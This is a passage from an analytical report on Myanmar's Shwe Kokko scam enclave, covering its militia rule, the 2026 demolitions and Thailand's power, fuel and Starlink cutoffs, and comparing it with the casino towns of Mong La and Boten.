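Shwe Kokko was never legally a special economic zone. In 2020 Myanmar recognised only three, at Thilawa, Dawei and Kyaukphyu. Under its 2014 zone law, the national government must form a central body, which then appoints a management body for each zone. Yatai instead published its own "Provisional Rules", in which it claimed that the Karen State government had approved the zone and authorised its management committee. The state's chief minister told Naw Betty Han that the project had been under the national government's authority since the investment commission approved its first phase, which consisted of the villas.

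Yatai's terms were also more generous than the law allowed. The company offered investors ten years without income tax, while the zone law gives eight. The law limits a developer's land permit to 50 years, extendable by 25, but Yatai reportedly had a 70-year lease, extendable to 99. The developers apparently wanted the name "special economic zone" because it reassured investors. They didn't need the legal status because the militia already provided most of what a state would have granted.

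### Land and entry

The militia took the land from the villagers. Early in 2017 its officers called Shwe Kokko's residents to a meeting in the village temple and told them that a "new city expansion" would need their fields. The villagers asked for $4,800 an acre, but the militia paid about $1,600. One resident told Naw Betty Han that the people who lost land did not dare argue. Yatai's representatives did not meet the villagers before work began.

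Myanmar Witness reports that the government provided the militia with 68 acres for commercial development in 2017, including part of the town. Even if all of that land was for Yatai's project, it is about 3 per cent of the area the town now covers.

Outsiders needed the militia's permission to enter. When Naw Betty Han visited in July 2019, a militia major had to drive because other people's vehicles could not enter the main construction site. Militia guards waved the major's car through a three-metre-high zinc-sheet fence, but Chinese guards inside still objected to photographs.

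Myanmar had no immigration or customs officers on this part of the border, and its officials could not enter the area without telling the militia first. Chinese workers came across the river from Thailand, apparently without Myanmar visas, and by late 2018 local people estimated their number at 10,000. In May 2019 the state's security minister, a serving army colonel, made what the chief minister called surprise checks. He reported about 100 Chinese workers, all with passports, and no construction outside the approved area. Two months later Naw Betty Han saw at least several hundred Chinese workers and construction across a wide area. Either the militia knew about the minister's visit in advance or he deliberately ignored what was there.

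In 2022 an immigration official in Myawaddy counted 1,225 Chinese nationals living legally in Shwe Kokko but could not say how many others worked there illegally. Myanmar's officials mostly knew about the people who had chosen to register, whereas Laos had officers at the immigration desks of the Golden Triangle zone, working alongside company staff.

### Armed force

The militia officially had about 3,000 soldiers in 13 battalions in early 2021, and Saw Chit Thu claimed another 5,000 in reserve. It often bought its own weapons on the black market, including automatic rifles and armoured Humvees. Yatai had guards too. Local people estimated that about 1,000 of the Chinese workers had security training, and some had served in the Chinese army.

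The ordinary police were too weak to confront the militia. At a public meeting in Myawaddy in September 2019, a resident described asking the police to act against Chinese lawbreakers. The police had replied by asking whether the residents could protect them, since the militia outnumbered all the town's police units combined.

Observers disagree about whether the army could control the militia. The Karen Peace Support Network argues that it could, and that the city could never have gone ahead without the generals' approval. It points out that regulations put 30 army officers in every militia battalion and that six army camps surrounded Shwe Kokko. It also concludes that senior commanders probably had shares in the project. Cheng regards the militia as Saw Chit Thu's personal army, under the national army in name only.

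The officers and camps are good evidence that the army knew about the construction and, by not acting, at least tolerated it. They are weaker evidence that the army could have stopped the project. The army's confrontation with the militia in the winter of 2020–21 is a better test of its control. The briefing includes no documents to support its claim about shares.

### Law and revenue

Yatai's rules worked as local law for the businesses that moved in. Yatai also had its own payment system, an app called Fincy, which a Singapore company launched in 2020 without Myanmar's approval. People used it to gamble and to send money into the town. The Singapore company withdrew that August, after press reports exposed the arrangement.

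Workers had little protection. Employers offered free accommodation and more than $900 a month, which was very good pay by local standards, but anyone who left within six months owed the employer compensation. Cheng notes that workers had no legal recourse in Myanmar, Thailand or China. By 2022 some employers in the town were running online scams and holding people who wanted to leave until they paid.

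In November 2025 the militia's spokesman, Naing Maung Zaw, denied that it had any part in crime and said that it was merely leasing land. But the militia also guarded the gates and held a share in the developer, so it was at least well informed about what happened in Shwe Kokko. It needs the money because it pays its soldiers' salaries and supports reserves that the army does not fund, so any income from Shwe Kokko helps to maintain the force that protects the town.

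### The investigation of 2020

The civilian government of the time tried to stop the project. In early 2019, Karen State ordered the company to stop building outside the approved area. Saw Chit Thu announced a suspension that August, but local people said construction continued.

On 16 June 2020 the national government opened an investigation into illegal casinos and breaches of the investment rules. Inspectors began visiting every two weeks, and this time construction did stop. China helped by publicly distancing itself from the project. She Zhijiang had promoted the city as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's programme of foreign infrastructure projects, but in August the Chinese embassy called it "a third-country investment" that had nothing to do with the programme. In October the army said it was investigating three of its own officers for alleged corruption linked to the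 project.

The dispute then became a confrontation between the army and the militia. On 10 December the army moved troops into Myawaddy, and the militia locked down Shwe Kokko. Over the next two days soldiers seized almost 150 unlicensed vehicles that had come in through the militia's trade gates. The army told Saw Chit Thu and two other leaders to give up their most profitable businesses or resign. On 12 January 2021 the authorities cut off electricity to Shwe Kokko, and Saw Chit Thu offered his resignation that evening.

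Thousands of his soldiers then threatened to leave with him. Three days later the army sent a lieutenant-general to ask them to reconsider, but it still insisted that the three leaders leave. The army could frighten the militia's leaders but could not easily replace them, because it risked losing the whole force, possibly to a rival Karen army. This outcome does not quite fit either the Karen Peace Support Network's account of total army control or Cheng's account of a private army.

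Naw Betty Han and colleagues interviewed analysts who disagreed about why the army put pressure on the militia. Min Zaw Oo, who directs a Myanmar peace institute, thought the civilian government had compelled the army to act against its most reliable militia. Richard Horsey, a political analyst, thought the army itself wanted to stop the militia from becoming too powerful to control, and that it saw its chance when pandemic border closures cut the militia's income.

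### The coup and the new name

Official pressure on Shwe Kokko ended after the army overthrew the civilian government on 1 February 2021. Saw Chit Thu at first declared that his forces would not take sides, but they were soon helping the army against the KNU, which had sheltered opponents of the coup. By May the militia's casinos and trade gates were open again. Frontier Myanmar's *With conflict escalating, Karen BGF gets back to business* reported that the militia's support for the army appeared to have won it permission to resume business. One militia member had heard that the army would join the Shwe Kokko project as a partner.

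No text of this bargain is public, but the timing fits Min Zaw Oo's explanation well, since the pressure ended when the government that had demanded it fell. Horsey's explanation could still be partly true, because the army suddenly had a war to fight and could not risk weakening an ally. The government of Laos gains taxes and a share of the business from its enclave, whereas Myanmar's generals gained soldiers, who were probably worth much more to them in 2021 than rent from a housing estate.

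In March 2024 the militia announced that it was separating from the army, would no longer rely on army support and would call itself the Karen National Army (KNA). In *‘Business is back’*, Naw Betty Han describes this as partly an attempt to repair its reputation, but finds that new financial pressures had made the militia more dependent on the scam industry. The break was also incomplete. Soldiers kept wearing the old badges and uniforms, and two years later the KNA supported the army's operation in Shwe Kokko.

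New tenants, many of them from Laukkai in northern Myanmar, were arriving at about the time of the name change. Karen News' *Telecom Scamming Operations Restart in Shwe Kokko* (2024) reported that most fraud businesses in the town had stopped work the previous October but restarted at the end of March.

Weeks later a militia commander gave foreign scam operators until 31 October to leave, according to Karen News' *BGF Militia leader Instructs Foreign Scammers to Leave their Myawaddy Shwe Kokko* (2024). The order evidently failed, because local people told the BBC during a visit in early 2025 that scam businesses were still operating.

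Foreign governments mostly responded with sanctions. Britain sanctioned She Zhijiang and Saw Chit Thu in December 2023. The European Union sanctioned Saw Chit Thu and two other militia leaders in October 2024, and the United States sanctioned the KNA, Saw Chit Thu and two of his sons in May 2025.

### The arrest and extradition of She Zhijiang

Thai police arrested She Zhijiang in August 2022 at China's request. Newsday (2025) reports that the Chinese warrant dated from 2014, before the Shwe Kokko project existed. A Thai court ordered his extradition in May 2024, and he appealed, according to The Standard's *Thailand extradites gambling kingpin She Zhijiang to China*. He lost the appeal on 10 November 2025. Thailand handed him over two days later, and a Chinese plane took him to Nanjing.

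China accuses his group of running more than 200 gambling platforms, which handled over 2.7 billion yuan ($379 million). The police also say the group sheltered 248 fraud operations in 29 compounds at Yatai New City, according to Caixin Global's *Fugitive Tycoon Behind $15 Billion Myanmar Gambling Hub Extradited to China* (2025). These remain accusations, and there appear to be no public reports of a trial or verdict as of early December 2026.

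He denies deliberate wrongdoing. From prison in Thailand he told the BBC that his company would "never accept telecom fraud and scams", but conceded that scammers had probably come, because the city was "completely open to anyone". His company admits that he was in the gambling industry, in a statement quoted in Khaosod English's *Thailand Extradites a Suspect in Illegal Gambling Operations to China* (2025). He also says that China turned against him after he had built the city on its instructions. In an earlier statement, in OCCRP's *Gambling Tycoon's Partners Abandon Him as Extradition to China Looms*, his company asked why Beijing had singled him out.

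The claim that the city was open to anyone is hard to reconcile with the fence and guards that Naw Betty Han saw in 2019. A developer that controls who enters can find out what its tenants do, particularly if 248 of them are in the same line of business. His claim about Chinese instructions is harder to judge. The embassy's 2020 statement contradicts it, but an embassy would probably disown an embarrassing project whatever officials had said in private. The Karen Peace Support Network had already found that several of his supposed official links were exaggerated and that one "state-owned" partner was fake.

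After his arrest, a Yatai official predicted that it would have no effect on Shwe Kokko. This was largely right, and the town stayed open. Another executive, He Yingxiong, took over Yatai's operations and told the BBC in 2025 that the company was simply a property developer. The town could continue under a new developer because the militia still held the land and the weapons.

### The demolitions of 2026

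On 25 May 2026 Myanmar's military government began demolishing buildings in Shwe Kokko, with the KNA's support. It had identified 322 buildings as illegal and marked 77 of them for demolition. By 26 July it had announced that the work was complete, having used machinery on 57 buildings and explosives on 20.

Myanmar Witness followed the operation day by day and published its study on 10 August. It collected footage from state media and two Chinese-language outlets and located each building by matching landmarks with satellite images. It compared these locations with the official demolition maps, used lower-resolution satellite images to check when buildings had changed, and tested the published pictures for the invisible watermarks that some AI image tools add.

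The first weeks of demolition went broadly as announced. All 57 buildings demolished with machinery appeared to be expensive riverside villas. Myanmar had approved 59 luxury villas in 2018, so the army may have demolished much of the only legal part of the city, although the study does not identify the demolished villas as the approved ones.

From July, the state's reports of demolitions became unreliable. The researchers could not verify ten of the demolitions it reported, but they found eleven demolished buildings that it had not listed. In eight cases where the state had published a map position, the building in the footage stood elsewhere, roughly 400 metres to a kilometre away by the study's coordinates. The buildings were also much smaller than state media said, as seven cases show.

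| Date in July 2026 | Reported height | Height that Myanmar Witness found | AI-edited image found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 storeys | 4 storeys | Yes |
| 10 | 8 storeys | 4 storeys | No |
| 14 | 12 storeys | 2 storeys | No |
| 16 | 12 storeys | 7 storeys | Yes |
| 19 | 12 storeys | Two buildings of 3 storeys each | Yes |
| 22 | 17 storeys | 7 storeys | Yes |
| 26 | 17 storeys | 7 storeys | Yes |

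Seven published images carried a hidden AI watermark, and three also had the visible mark of Google's Gemini. Three buildings had lost their roofs before the explosion. A villa that fell on 10 July had a blue roof in the footage, but satellite images from June show no blue-roofed villa in the town.

The study has important limits. Heavy cloud hid the town from satellites for much of June and July, and official footage often showed little except the building itself, which made the building hard to locate. The researchers concentrated on cases where the evidence conflicted, so the table does not show how often state media told the truth. They could not establish who altered the buildings or why, or which buildings scammers had used. Demolition crews often strip a building before knocking it down, so a missing roof may have an innocent explanation.

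The wrong positions, wrong heights and edited pictures are much harder to explain innocently when they occur together. The number of demolished buildings roughly matches the promised 77, but some were not the ones on the official list. Somebody may have spared large buildings on the list and blown up smaller ones instead. The study's evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it.

The official figures cast doubt on the crackdown even if every picture was genuine. The government left standing 245 buildings that it had called illegal, about three-quarters of the total. In March it had also blamed the KNU for sheltering scams in Shwe Kokko, but the KNA, not the KNU, controlled the town, and the KNA was now the army's partner in the demolitions.

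### Where the operators went

By September 2026 the KNA was moving Chinese scam operators out of Shwe Kokko every day, according to residents and officials quoted in Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*. The militia took them to Kyawkayhta, a village near the Thai border in an area where a KNU brigade operates. It hired local vehicles at high rates and sent armed escorts, which one driver said removed any worry about safety.

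The KNA bought the land for the new site in 2023 and began to build in 2025, the year before the demolitions. Online advertisements listed jobs for scam operators, cooks, cleaners and guards. A KNU official said his organisation had objected to the complex and banned it, but the KNA built it anyway, just outside the village.

These accounts need some caution because they come mainly from local witnesses and the KNU, a rival of the KNA with reasons to blame it. Some senior KNU members have also faced accusations over land for KK Park, another large scam compound near Myawaddy. However, the driver's account is specific, and similar moves have taken place all along the border.

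In November 2025 KNU forces seized a scam compound in the village of Minletpan. The operators moved to Thaybawboe, which is in the same township but controlled by a different Karen militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA). By late April 2026, after about a month of work, builders there had finished some of the new structures, according to Karen News' *Telecom scam networks in Myawaddy Township preparing to resume operations after relocation* (2026). In July the army warned the DKBA's leaders about scams, and operators began to leave Kyaukkhet, south of Myawaddy, for Payathonzu, another border town, according to Burma News International's *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure*. Burma News International's *Cyber Scam Operations Relocate to DKBA-Controlled Territory Amid Escalating Border Clashes* reported that by mid-September others were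 moving deeper into DKBA territory to escape fighting.

Closing one enclave at a time therefore mostly moves the business, as long as another armed group nearby will rent out land. Shwe Kokko itself grew this way, as gambling operators under pressure in Cambodia and the Philippines moved in, followed later by people from Laukkai. Operators lose money, time and staff with each move, and some may give up. Nobody has published a count of how many left Shwe Kokko in 2026 and how many started again, so the demolitions may have reduced the industry somewhat.

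The demolitions also left the militia's leaders in place. Myanmar Witness notes that most reported arrests have involved foreigners in low or middle positions, with no mention of the main organisers. But on 27 July, the day after the last demolition, Thailand issued an arrest warrant for Mote Thone, one of the three militia leaders whom the army had tried to remove in 2021. As long as those leaders keep their soldiers and land, they can open another site. A government that cannot arrest them can still try to cut off their sites' electricity, fuel and internet access, as Thailand did in February 2025.

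## Cutting off electricity, fuel and internet on the Thai-Myanmar border

Shwe Kokko has its own guards, but for years it got most of its electricity and much of its fuel and internet access from Thailand, across a river about 20 metres wide. Thailand cut the power in June 2023, and in February 2025 it cut power, internet and fuel to several border towns. Scam compounds in the area kept operating, mainly by burning diesel and putting satellite dishes on their roofs.

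### What Thailand supplied

The Provincial Electricity Authority, a Thai state utility, sold electricity at the border to Myanmar companies, which distributed it on the other side. Phaicharoen and Boonreak report in *Thai authority cuts electricity to 2 regions in southeastern Myanmar* that Shwe Kokko had a contract for 8 megawatts. That is not much for a town of casinos and high-rise offices, since about 3,000 electric kettles would use as much at once.

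Fuel came by truck. The Nation's *No significant impact on PTT from fuel cutoff to Myanmar border area* reports that Myanmar bought 15 to 20 million litres of petrol and diesel a month from OR, the retail arm of the Thai oil company PTT. Myawaddy alone had about 20 filling stations.

The compounds got phone and internet service through cables across the border and from Thai mobile towers whose signal reached the Myanmar side of the river. Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* reports that Thailand's telecoms regulator began checking the towers in May 2024 to make sure they served only Thailand. Thai investigators still occasionally find illegal cables.

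### The power cut of June 2023

Thailand cut off electricity to Shwe Kokko and a neighbouring area just after midnight on 6 June 2023, but the decision was largely Myanmar's. The local buyer's contract had expired in February. The buyer wanted a temporary extension, but Myanmar's embassy in Bangkok wrote that the military government would not renew the agreement. The Thai prime minister called the cut an internal matter for Myanmar. Saw Chit Thu, the militia's leader, had reportedly threatened to close the main border crossing in retaliation, but goods were still moving normally that day.

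The district chief on the Thai side said Shwe Kokko had five to ten generators ready. Burma News International's *Shwe Kokko city, notorious as gambling hub, rely on generators* reports that Chinese residents and wealthy businesses soon bought more, while villagers and small firms that could not afford one went without. Workers were putting up new power lines within about a week, and the militia was negotiating with Thailand.

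Thai power apparently came back, because Shwe Kokko had an 8-megawatt supply, with plans for 10, before the next big cut, but it was unreliable. In early 2025 the militia's spokesman said Thailand had been interrupting the electricity for months and people already relied on generators and solar panels. By then the operators had had twenty months to prepare for a longer cut.

### The three cuts of February 2025

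In January 2025 the rescue of a Chinese actor from a compound near Myawaddy frightened Chinese tourists into cancelling trips to Thailand. A senior Chinese police official then visited Mae Sot, the Thai town just across the border, to discuss the compounds. On 4 February, Thailand's National Security Council approved cutting off cross-border supplies of electricity, fuel and internet.

At nine the next morning the utility disconnected five supply points in Myawaddy, Payathonzu and Tachileik, a border town farther north. The five points had supplied 20.37 megawatts and earned the utility about 50 million baht ($1.4 million) a month. Thailand also cut internet links to the same areas and stopped fuel exports, and Thai officials call the combined measures the "three cuts". It banned exports of generators, solar panels, batteries and cables as well (Asia News Network, *Thailand bans exports of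 11 products to Myanmar, including fuel, citing fraud*, 2025).

Shwe Kokko was lit up that same night, when a reporter filmed it for Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025). Residents were evidently running generators. Tachileik, which borders Laos as well as Thailand, was already switching to Lao electricity, according to Thai News Agency's *Border power cuts disrupt Myanmar*.

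Anutin Charnvirakul, then Thailand's interior minister, did not seem troubled by any of this. He said that whether Myanmar found power elsewhere was "no longer our concern" and that nobody could now accuse Thailand of supporting crime. By that standard the cut succeeded at once, regardless of its effect on the compounds. The prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, wanted more, so the government also cut off fuel.

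### Fuel shortages and smuggling

The fuel ban came closer to stopping Shwe Kokko than the power cut did, partly because Myanmar's army joined in. Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar junta blocks fuel to eastern border scam center town* (2025) reported on 10 February that soldiers were holding more than 40 fuel trucks at a checkpoint on the road from the interior. With both normal routes closed, Shwe Kokko sold out of fuel. A Myawaddy resident said nobody there could use a car, but that doesn't show how much diesel the compounds had stored.

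The shortage eased within weeks, at least for people with the right connections. By 11 March, armed groups were helping the scam gangs get fuel, according to residents cited in Radio Free Asia's *Thailand’s power and fuel cuts hurting ordinary Myanmar residents* (2025). Drivers also filled their tanks in Mae Sot and sold the fuel back home. A year later the ban still exempted private vehicles that refuelled in Thailand, according to Thairath Online's *Taks Remote Districts Begin Limiting Fuel Purchases to 500 Baht per Vehicle* (2026).

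Smugglers also used the river. Petchkaew reports in *The world's cyber scam hub in Myanmar gets even dirtier* that the Thai side has more than 50 piers and that border patrols intercept only some of the fuel. A man arrested for trying to smuggle 30 barrels of diesel said he had paid about $1 a litre and could sell it across the river for up to $2.50.

Filling stations in Myawaddy were selling fuel again by early 2026, but ran short in March for different reasons. Mizzima's *Fuel shortages paralyze Myawaddy and Tachilek* (2026) attributes the March shortage to war in the Middle East, which had pushed up world oil prices, and to Thailand restricting exports to protect its own supply. It is unclear where the stations had been getting their fuel before then, because the "three cuts" still applied in the Thai province opposite and Myanmar had closed Myawaddy's main trade crossing from August 2025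 to May 2026.

Fuel prices roughly show how tight the ban was. The figure for 14 February comes from The Nation's *Myawaddy in crisis as oil prices soar to 135 baht per litre* (2025), and the last figure comes from Thairath Online's *Mae Sot Customs Seizes 36,000 Liters of Diesel Fuel from Two Trucks* (2026).

| Date | Place | Reported price of a litre of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Myawaddy | 10,000 kyat |
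| 10 February 2025 | Shwe Kokko | Almost 20,000 kyat, before it sold out |
| 14 February 2025 | Myawaddy | 135 baht (about $4) |
| 11 March 2025 | Myawaddy | 7,000 kyat |
| 1 March 2026 | Myawaddy | 4,850 kyat |
| June 2026 | Myanmar | Over 100 baht (about $3) |

The kyat and baht prices are hard to compare because Myanmar's official exchange rate is far from the market rate. Judging by the kyat prices alone, petrol seems to have returned to about its pre-ban price by early 2026. In June 2026 the fuel in the two seized trucks was worth about 42 baht a litre in Thailand, less than half its price across the river, so smuggling was still very profitable.

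Thailand also had reason to limit the cutoffs. The Nation's *Thailand clarifies oil exports to Lao PDR and Myanmar amid crisis* (2026) reports that Thailand was still shipping about five million litres of oil a day to Laos and Myanmar in March 2026. A major Thai power plant burns gas from Myanmar, and officials feared losing that gas if they stopped the shipments.

### Life on diesel

The generators mostly came from China. The honorary president of the local Thai chamber of commerce told Petchkaew that he had no record of diesel generator exports from Thailand. Goods for Shwe Kokko arrived at a Thai seaport in sealed containers and went straight to the border as transit cargo, which customs officers do not normally inspect. A ban on Thai exports therefore did little to stop Chinese generators from crossing Thailand.

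Petchkaew saw generators of more than 800 kVA, or roughly 640 kilowatts each, in Shwe Kokko's business district. A dozen of them could replace all the electricity the town used to buy from Thailand. Petchkaew also describes quieter Spanish generators in residential areas as 450 kVA, but the tank size and running time in the article fit a machine a tenth as powerful. One worker claimed that a single big business had over a hundred generators. This is also doubtful if the worker meant the large ones, because a hundred of them would produce about eight times as much electricity as the whole town used to buy.

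A worker in another compound near Myawaddy said that the office generators ran in rotation to keep the power on constantly, while the dormitories had no power between five and eight in the morning because of refuelling and maintenance. In Shwe Kokko, casinos and karaoke bars stayed open, but the town was much dimmer at night and the fireworks for jackpot winners stopped. People on the Thai side of the river could hear the generators day and night.

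A diesel generator produces a little under four kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre of fuel. To generate 8 megawatts around the clock, Shwe Kokko would need about 50,000 litres a day, or 1.5 million litres a month. This is at most a tenth of what OR used to sell to Myanmar. A ban that stopped 90 per cent of the old trade could therefore still leave enough for the town if its militia could get fuel before other buyers.

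At the smuggler's top price of $2.50 a litre, the fuel would cost about $3.8 million a month. That is up to seven times the town's share of the Thai utility's old revenue. It is also about what 3,800 scam workers would earn at $1,000 a month, the wage of one worker there. The actual cost was probably lower, since the town is unlikely to have used all 8 megawatts all the time. It was a serious expense, but a large fraud business could pay it.

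### Starlink and the return to cables

The compounds replaced Thai internet service with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. Its dishes fit in a backpack and are easy to smuggle. An aid worker quoted in The Nation's *Myanmar Scammers Adopt Starlink in Bid to Evade Internet Blackout* (2025) said the dishes had begun to appear in 2023, after Thailand briefly tried to disrupt the gangs' phone and internet access.

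The International Justice Mission, a US group that fights human trafficking, used mobile phone location data from advertising tools and network providers to count Starlink connections at eight large compounds. It found 2,492 in April 2025, more than double the number a year before, and thought the true figure might be higher. AFP, a news agency, photographed nearly 80 dishes on one roof at the KK Park compound.

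On 21 October 2025, a SpaceX vice-president announced that the company had found and switched off "over 2,500 Starlink Kits" near suspected scam compounds in Myanmar. The International Justice Mission's figure is very close, but it counts connections rather than kits. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* notes that it was unclear when the devices went offline.

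Starlink use in Myanmar appears to have started falling before the announcement. Up to 14 per cent of the country's internet users connected through Starlink in the summer of 2025. The share began to drop at the end of September and was below 7 per cent by 10 November, according to Malay Mail's *Scam crackdown slashes Starlink connections in Myanmar* (2025). These figures cover the whole country, including people with no connection to fraud, so they don't show how many compounds lost service.

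Kinetz (2025), in *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams*, found Starlink still working at two compounds in December. At one, three terminals had gone dead but a fourth still worked. Kinetz's news agency sent SpaceX the locations of both compounds, but SpaceX did not answer.

Even so, SpaceX disabled far more terminals remotely than the army and the militia seized in their raid on KK Park that October, when they took just 30. The compounds could buy fuel from many sellers, but they relied mainly on Starlink for satellite internet, and SpaceX could switch it off. US authorities could also put pressure on SpaceX, and in November they obtained warrants to seize terminals used in the compounds.

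By August 2026, scam centre operators south of Myawaddy had mostly stopped using Starlink. Terminals there had cost 100,000 to 300,000 baht on the black market, compared with a normal price of about 30,000, and by July the connection could barely support two phones. Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails* reports that the operators had switched to fibre-optic cables, which ran from Myawaddy through a conflict zone to compounds at the foot of a mountain. Local people suspected that part of the route went through Thailand, but the reporters could not confirm it.

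### The harm to ordinary residents

The cuts affected everyone in the border towns, and the scam compounds were among the best able to cope. In Payathonzu, many homes lost power while Chinese businesses, including scam centres, ran generators. The governor of Myawaddy asked Thailand to restore electricity to hospitals and government offices and to allow one fuel truck for each filling station. Residents also needed fuel to pump water, and the ban on batteries and solar panels removed an obvious substitute for grid power.

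The damage also spread to Mae Sot, where one shop owner told Frontier Myanmar that sales had fallen by about a quarter. A local business leader's claim that trade had come to a complete standstill was exaggerated for the border as a whole. According to Thai trade ministry figures in *Call-centre crackdown takes a toll on Thai-Myanmar border trade in Feb* (2025), total exports to Myanmar fell by only 0.6 per cent in February, although exports of diesel and other refined fuels fell by 61 per cent.

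Cutting off Starlink carries a similar risk. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that 80 of Myanmar's 330 cities have no conventional internet access, and aid workers, doctors and journalists there depend on satellite internet. SpaceX can avoid most of this harm by disabling individual terminals, if somebody identifies the right ones, but power cuts and fuel bans are much harder to target.

### Did the cut-offs work?

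The simplest evidence that the cutoffs failed is that construction continued at the scam compounds, which suggests their operators expected to stay. AFP's analysis of satellite images, in Free Malaysia Today's *Myanmar scam centres using Musk’s Starlink booming despite crackdown* (2025), found dozens of buildings going up or changing at KK Park between March and September 2025. C4ADS, a US non-profit that analyses conflicts, found construction or expansion since January at 14 of 21 compounds around Myawaddy, as Kinetz reports. New solar panels had also appeared.

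Thailand also supplied some of the building materials for the scam compounds. Petchkaew found that Thailand exported an average of 30,000 tonnes of cement and concrete to Myanmar each month, plus nearly 3,000 tonnes of steel reinforcing bars, because the ban did not cover them. Not all of this went to the compounds, but restricting these exports would have been a first step towards stopping them from growing.

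Still, the construction shows only that the business survived, and it might have grown faster with cheap power. The KNA gave some evidence that the cuts hurt. On 1 March 2025 it publicly asked Thailand to restore electricity and fuel, and said it had freed 7,141 foreigners from scam compounds, according to Karen News' *Karen BGF Asks Thai Government to End Electricity and Fuel Ban* (2025). The militia cited hardship for local people, which was real, but it also had an interest in restoring supplies to its tenants. Some operators moved to other towns or to Cambodia.

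These results are hard to credit to the cuts alone. China was pressing Thailand and Myanmar at the same time, and the militia might have released workers anyway to ease that pressure. The later loss of Starlink overlapped with the army's raid on KK Park. Nobody can say how much fraud the cuts prevented without a count of calls or victims before and after. Thailand's cybercrime police chief said in July 2025 that he had no precise figures on whether fraudulent calls abroad had fallen, and that as many as 100,000 people might still be working in the compounds.

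The same police chief admitted that smuggled fuel and Starlink equipment were severely undermining the policy. This supports a more generous reading, that Thailand never tried a complete cut-off. It announced the measures beforehand, left the private-vehicle exception in place, and let Chinese generators through in sealed containers. Shwe Kokko did run out of fuel in the few days when Thailand and Myanmar's army blocked supplies together.

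A tighter blockade would probably have done more, but this one leaked partly because Thai traders and smugglers earned money from the fuel, residents needed it, and Thailand wanted Myanmar's gas. Any neighbour that cuts off an enclave is likely to face similar pressures, which grow the longer the cut lasts. In July 2026, during the demolitions in Shwe Kokko, Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns* cited a resident who said that scams in the area were continuing on a slightly reduced scale and that large-scale construction was under way on the edge of the town.

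Online fraud survives these cut-offs unusually well because it runs on phones, ordinary computers and air conditioning. An analyst interviewed in *The Monthly Roundup*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, says that diesel generators and Starlink now let scam centres operate almost anywhere. A neighbour's cut-off tends to raise their costs rather than close them, as long as the enclave has cash and an armed group that can bring in fuel. Even at full demand, Shwe Kokko needed only about three truckloads of diesel a day.

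## Mong La, Boten and O'Smach: enclaves closed from outside

Thailand's cuts made Shwe Kokko more expensive to run but did not close it. China had already closed two casino towns on its border, Mong La in Myanmar and Boten in Laos, partly by similar means. In December 2025 Thailand's army captured two casino and scam complexes at O'Smach in Cambodia. Gambling later returned to Mong La but not to Boten, and Thai soldiers still held O'Smach in September 2026.

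### Mong La

Mong La is the capital of Special Region 4, a strip of eastern Shan State on the Chinese border. The region is controlled by an armed group, the National Democratic Alliance Army (NDAA), which signed a ceasefire with Myanmar's government in June 1989 under its leader, Sai Leun. Crisis Group reports that neither Myanmar's army nor its civilian officials can enter without permission. The NDAA therefore controlled the land, entry to it and the armed forces there, but Mong La's electricity, telecoms and most of its gamblers came from China.

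China first restricted access to Mong La in September 2003, after a Chinese official's relative reportedly lost more than $100,000 in a single visit. According to The Irrawaddy's *The Rise and Fall of Burma's Casino Capital* (2006), China massed troops on the border, ordered its citizens home, limited visas and threatened to punish anyone who stayed overnight. The casinos probably lost a lot of business, but some kept operating for more than a year.

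In 2005 a casino in Mong La held several Chinese citizens for ransom over unpaid debts. There were also claims that Chinese provincial officials had been gambling in the town with state funds. China closed the border crossing and cut off the electricity, and the casinos shut. New Mandala's *Casino Royale...or some such, in Mong La, Shan State, Burma* describes a visit that February, just after the town had ceased to be a gambling centre. A year later, a guard at what had been the leading casino told The Irrawaddy that it had not reopened.

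Closing the crossing probably did more damage than cutting the power. Casinos can run on generators, as those in Shwe Kokko later did, and Crisis Group attributes the casino closures to the loss of clients. Zhao Wei, who had run casinos in Mong La since 2001, was one of the owners who lost clients. The closure of the crossing probably prompted his move to Laos, where he founded the Golden Triangle zone.

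Casinos later reopened around Mong La. Frontier Myanmar's *Mong La, Myanmar’s dreary sleaze capital* describes gamblers hurrying into one of a cluster of large, gaudy buildings in the rice fields, a few miles past the region's checkpoint. In another account, a visitor met a man from Heilongjiang, in China's far north-east, who had spent a month gambling in the town. In 2023 Crisis Group still described Mong La as a key centre of illicit activity.

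The NDAA had kept its land and soldiers throughout, so it could allow casinos to reopen once China let gamblers cross. China may not have objected strongly. Crisis Group finds that Beijing enforces the law selectively along its borders and has ignored much of the crime in places run by groups friendly to it.

### Boten

In 2003 Laos leased 21 square kilometres at Boten, on its border with China's Yunnan province, to a Chinese-run developer for 99 years. The founder, Huang Minxuan, had been involved in a casino in Myanmar until a Chinese crackdown on border gambling closed it. In Forbes Asia's *Bungle in The Jungle* (2011), Huang put spending on the project at $200 million to $300 million but did not say where the money came from.

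A senior Lao planning official told the magazine that nobody knew why the government had allowed the project or what the investors had paid. Pinkaew Laungaramsri, the scholar who calls Laos a broker state, estimated the concession fee at $700,000 a year until 2010 and $2 million a year from 2011.

Laos gave up almost all control over entry. It moved its customs posts to the south of the zone, and Chinese visitors could enter without a visa. The developer ran its own police in the strip between the two countries. Laos also moved the original villagers to roadside settlements 20 kilometres away. One of them told the magazine that the compensation had seemed fair but that they now had no rice and no fields.

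The casino opened in 2006, according to Sixth Tone, and at its peak the town drew some 10,000 people a day. Touts toured Chinese border towns in vans, offering free gambling trips. Casinos then lent the visitors money at extortionate rates, and detained and beat those who could not repay it, according to a March 2010 Chinese foreign ministry warning reported in Radio Free Asia's *Casino in Business Despite Allegations*. Gamblers who escaped described torture and said their captors had demanded ransom from their families. Residents told Forbes Asia that people had dumped bodies in the river.

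The developer, Golden Boten City Ltd, admitted there had been problems but said little-known foreign operators ran the casinos. Yatai later made much the same defence at Shwe Kokko, calling itself a property developer. The defence is weaker at Boten, because the developer was also responsible for policing the town.

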